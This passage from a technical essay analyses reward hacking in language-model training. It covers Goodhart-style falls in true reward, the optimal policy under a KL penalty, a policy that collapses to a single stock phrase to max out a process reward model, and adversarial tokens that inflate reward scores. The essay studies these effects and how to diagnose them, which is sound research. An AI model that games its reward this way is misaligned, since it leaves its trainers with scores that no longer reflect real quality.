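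Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such a fall occurs in 30,400 cases from small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They generated true rewards at random and made imperfect versions by mixing in other random rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the cases. They also derived a rule for stopping before any fall, which requires a known limit on how much the true and imperfect rewards differ. The rule always prevented a fall in their experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

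The researchers' blog post about the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, drew two objections from commenters that matter for language models. One is that training a language model is probably very unlike moving through the polytope in the steepest direction. The other is that the worst failures are failures of generalization. If a learned reward is within ε of true quality for every possible response, the response it scores highest can be at most 2ε worse than the truly best one, because the reward can overrate the top-scoring response by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε. A degenerate output can therefore score highest only if the reward model is badly wrong about at least one response. The polytope shows how an optimizer reaches such an error, but not why the reward model has it.

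Linearity also doesn't explain why a policy gives the same response to different prompts. That happens only if one response scores near the maximum for every prompt, or if the policy can't tell the prompts apart. Tiwari and colleagues saw the first case when they trained a small policy against Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model that looks for the first wrong step. Within 100 training steps, the average reward reached 1.0, accuracy fell to zero, and the policy answered only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

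### How a KL penalty moves the optimum

A KL penalty makes the objective curved, so the best policy is no longer at a corner. Instead, it gives each response y a probability π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ), where π₀ is the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the optimum, a small change in any probability must leave the objective unchanged, so for every response

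r(y) − β · ( log( π(y)/π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0,

where λ is the same number for all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for π(y) gives the formula.

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) shows that no other policy does as well and notes that physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

Suppose the starting model writes a certain degenerate string with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and ordinary text otherwise. Suppose also that all ordinary text has the same score and the string scores 30 points more. The best policy then writes the string more often than ordinary text when 30/β is greater than ln(10¹⁰⁰) ≈ 230.3, which means β is below about 0.13.

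| β | Odds of the string against ordinary text |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10⁻³⁵ |
| 0.15 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.13 | 1.7 |
| 0.12 | 4 × 10⁸ |
| 0.10 | 2 × 10³⁰ |

The change is abrupt. At a β of 0.15 nobody would ever see the string, but at 0.12 the best policy would write almost nothing else. A developer who lowers the penalty gradually may see no warning in the outputs, although actual training may never find the string.

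Two features of real rewards move this threshold. First, ordinary answers differ in quality, and a weaker penalty also shifts the policy towards the best of them, which makes them harder to overtake. If their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the string leads their average by 30, β has to fall to about 0.11. Second, many similar strings may score equally high. The threshold then depends on their combined probability under the starting model. With 10⁴⁰ such strings, each with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the total is 10⁻⁶⁰ and the threshold rises to about 0.22. The counting argument therefore applies even with a penalty, but only to the extent that the number of strings makes up for the improbability of each one.

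*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model gives every response a nonzero probability, so does the best penalized policy, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. The proof is correct, but it offers little reassurance because a nonzero probability can be tiny. In the last row of the table, ordinary text has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring responses that the starting model can produce, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so these are the highest-scoring of all possible responses.

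A real policy may also be unable to represent the ideal mixture. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a yes/no reward and a small β, training then tends towards a policy that almost always writes the same accepted response. For example, a varied policy might have 99% of its responses accepted at a divergence of 1 nat, while a single-response policy has 100% accepted at 20 nats. The single-response policy scores higher when β is below 0.01/19, or about 0.0005. This can happen even if the reward model makes no errors.

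The formula also gives the average gain in learned reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that this gain is β times the sum of two KL divergences, one in each direction between the best policy and the starting model. If the starting model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the gain is σ · √(2 · KL), so it grows with the square root of the divergence. The proxy scores of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's policies eventually rose roughly with the square root too. Their policies weren't at this optimum, but normally distributed scores could explain the rise in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

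### Telling the explanations apart

None of these derivations explains why a particular degenerate string scores high. Three explanations remain. The string may extend a trend in the comparisons, it may be an accidental peak of the kind the counting argument predicts, or it may contain a pattern that was already associated with high scores in the training data, like the final 7 in Pang and colleagues' Sudoku grids. The table shows what each explanation predicts for three tests.

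| Test | Extended trend | Accidental peak | Trace of training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add more of the favoured feature than any training response had | The score keeps rising | The score changes erratically | The score levels off or falls |
| Replace a few tokens at random | The score falls slightly | The score collapses | The score falls only if the pattern is lost |
| Train a second reward model on the same comparisons | It favours the same feature | It gives the string a low or middling score | It favours the same pattern |

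The third test works best if the two reward models start from different language models, because a shared starting point could cause both to give accidentally high scores to the same token sequences.

In Tiwari and colleagues' results, the 100 tokens that raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score were mostly formatting marks and connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which are common in correct solutions. On eight flawed solutions from the following year's competition, the same tokens raised the average score from 0.305 to 0.924. Scores also stayed high when the tokens were changed slightly. By the researchers' measure, the high-scoring region was 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens. Because the region is broad and the tokens are familiar, the high scores seem more likely to come from patterns in the training data than from chance.

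The gain may also keep growing as tokens are added. With this model, it was about 0.007 per token for both 50 and 100 tokens, as if each token added a fixed amount. But the two sets of tokens came from separate searches, and a 7-billion-parameter version of the model did no better with 100 tokens than with 50. Its average rose from 0.287 to 0.352 with 50 tokens and to only 0.346 with 100.

They also trained a policy against the smaller model and then had its solutions reworded without changing the mathematics. On the later competition's problems, the starting policy averaged 0.246, the trained policy 0.641 and the reworded solutions 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on the exact wording. An accidental peak should lose nearly all of its gain when the wording changes, but these solutions kept more than half of theirs.

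Length needs a more careful test, because the top score should rise with the length limit under two of the three explanations. If each token adds a fixed amount, the top score grows in proportion to the length. If high scores are accidents, with independent scores that follow a bell curve, it grows with the square root of the length. If the reward reflects a pattern that fits within 1,024 tokens, raising the limit beyond that doesn't raise the top score. A single increase in the limit can't distinguish the first two explanations, because the scale of the scores is arbitrary, but two successive doublings can. If the limit goes from 1,024 tokens to 2,048 and then to 4,096, the second rise in the top score should be twice the first under the additive explanation, but only about 1.4 times the first if high scores are accidents.

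Both predictions are about the highest possible score at each length, and a search may miss that score by more at 4,096 tokens than at 1,024. A score near its ceiling would also level off, whatever was raising it. A simpler check is to take a string that an optimizer has already found, add copies of one fragment without changing the rest, and see whether each copy raises the score by about as much as the one before.
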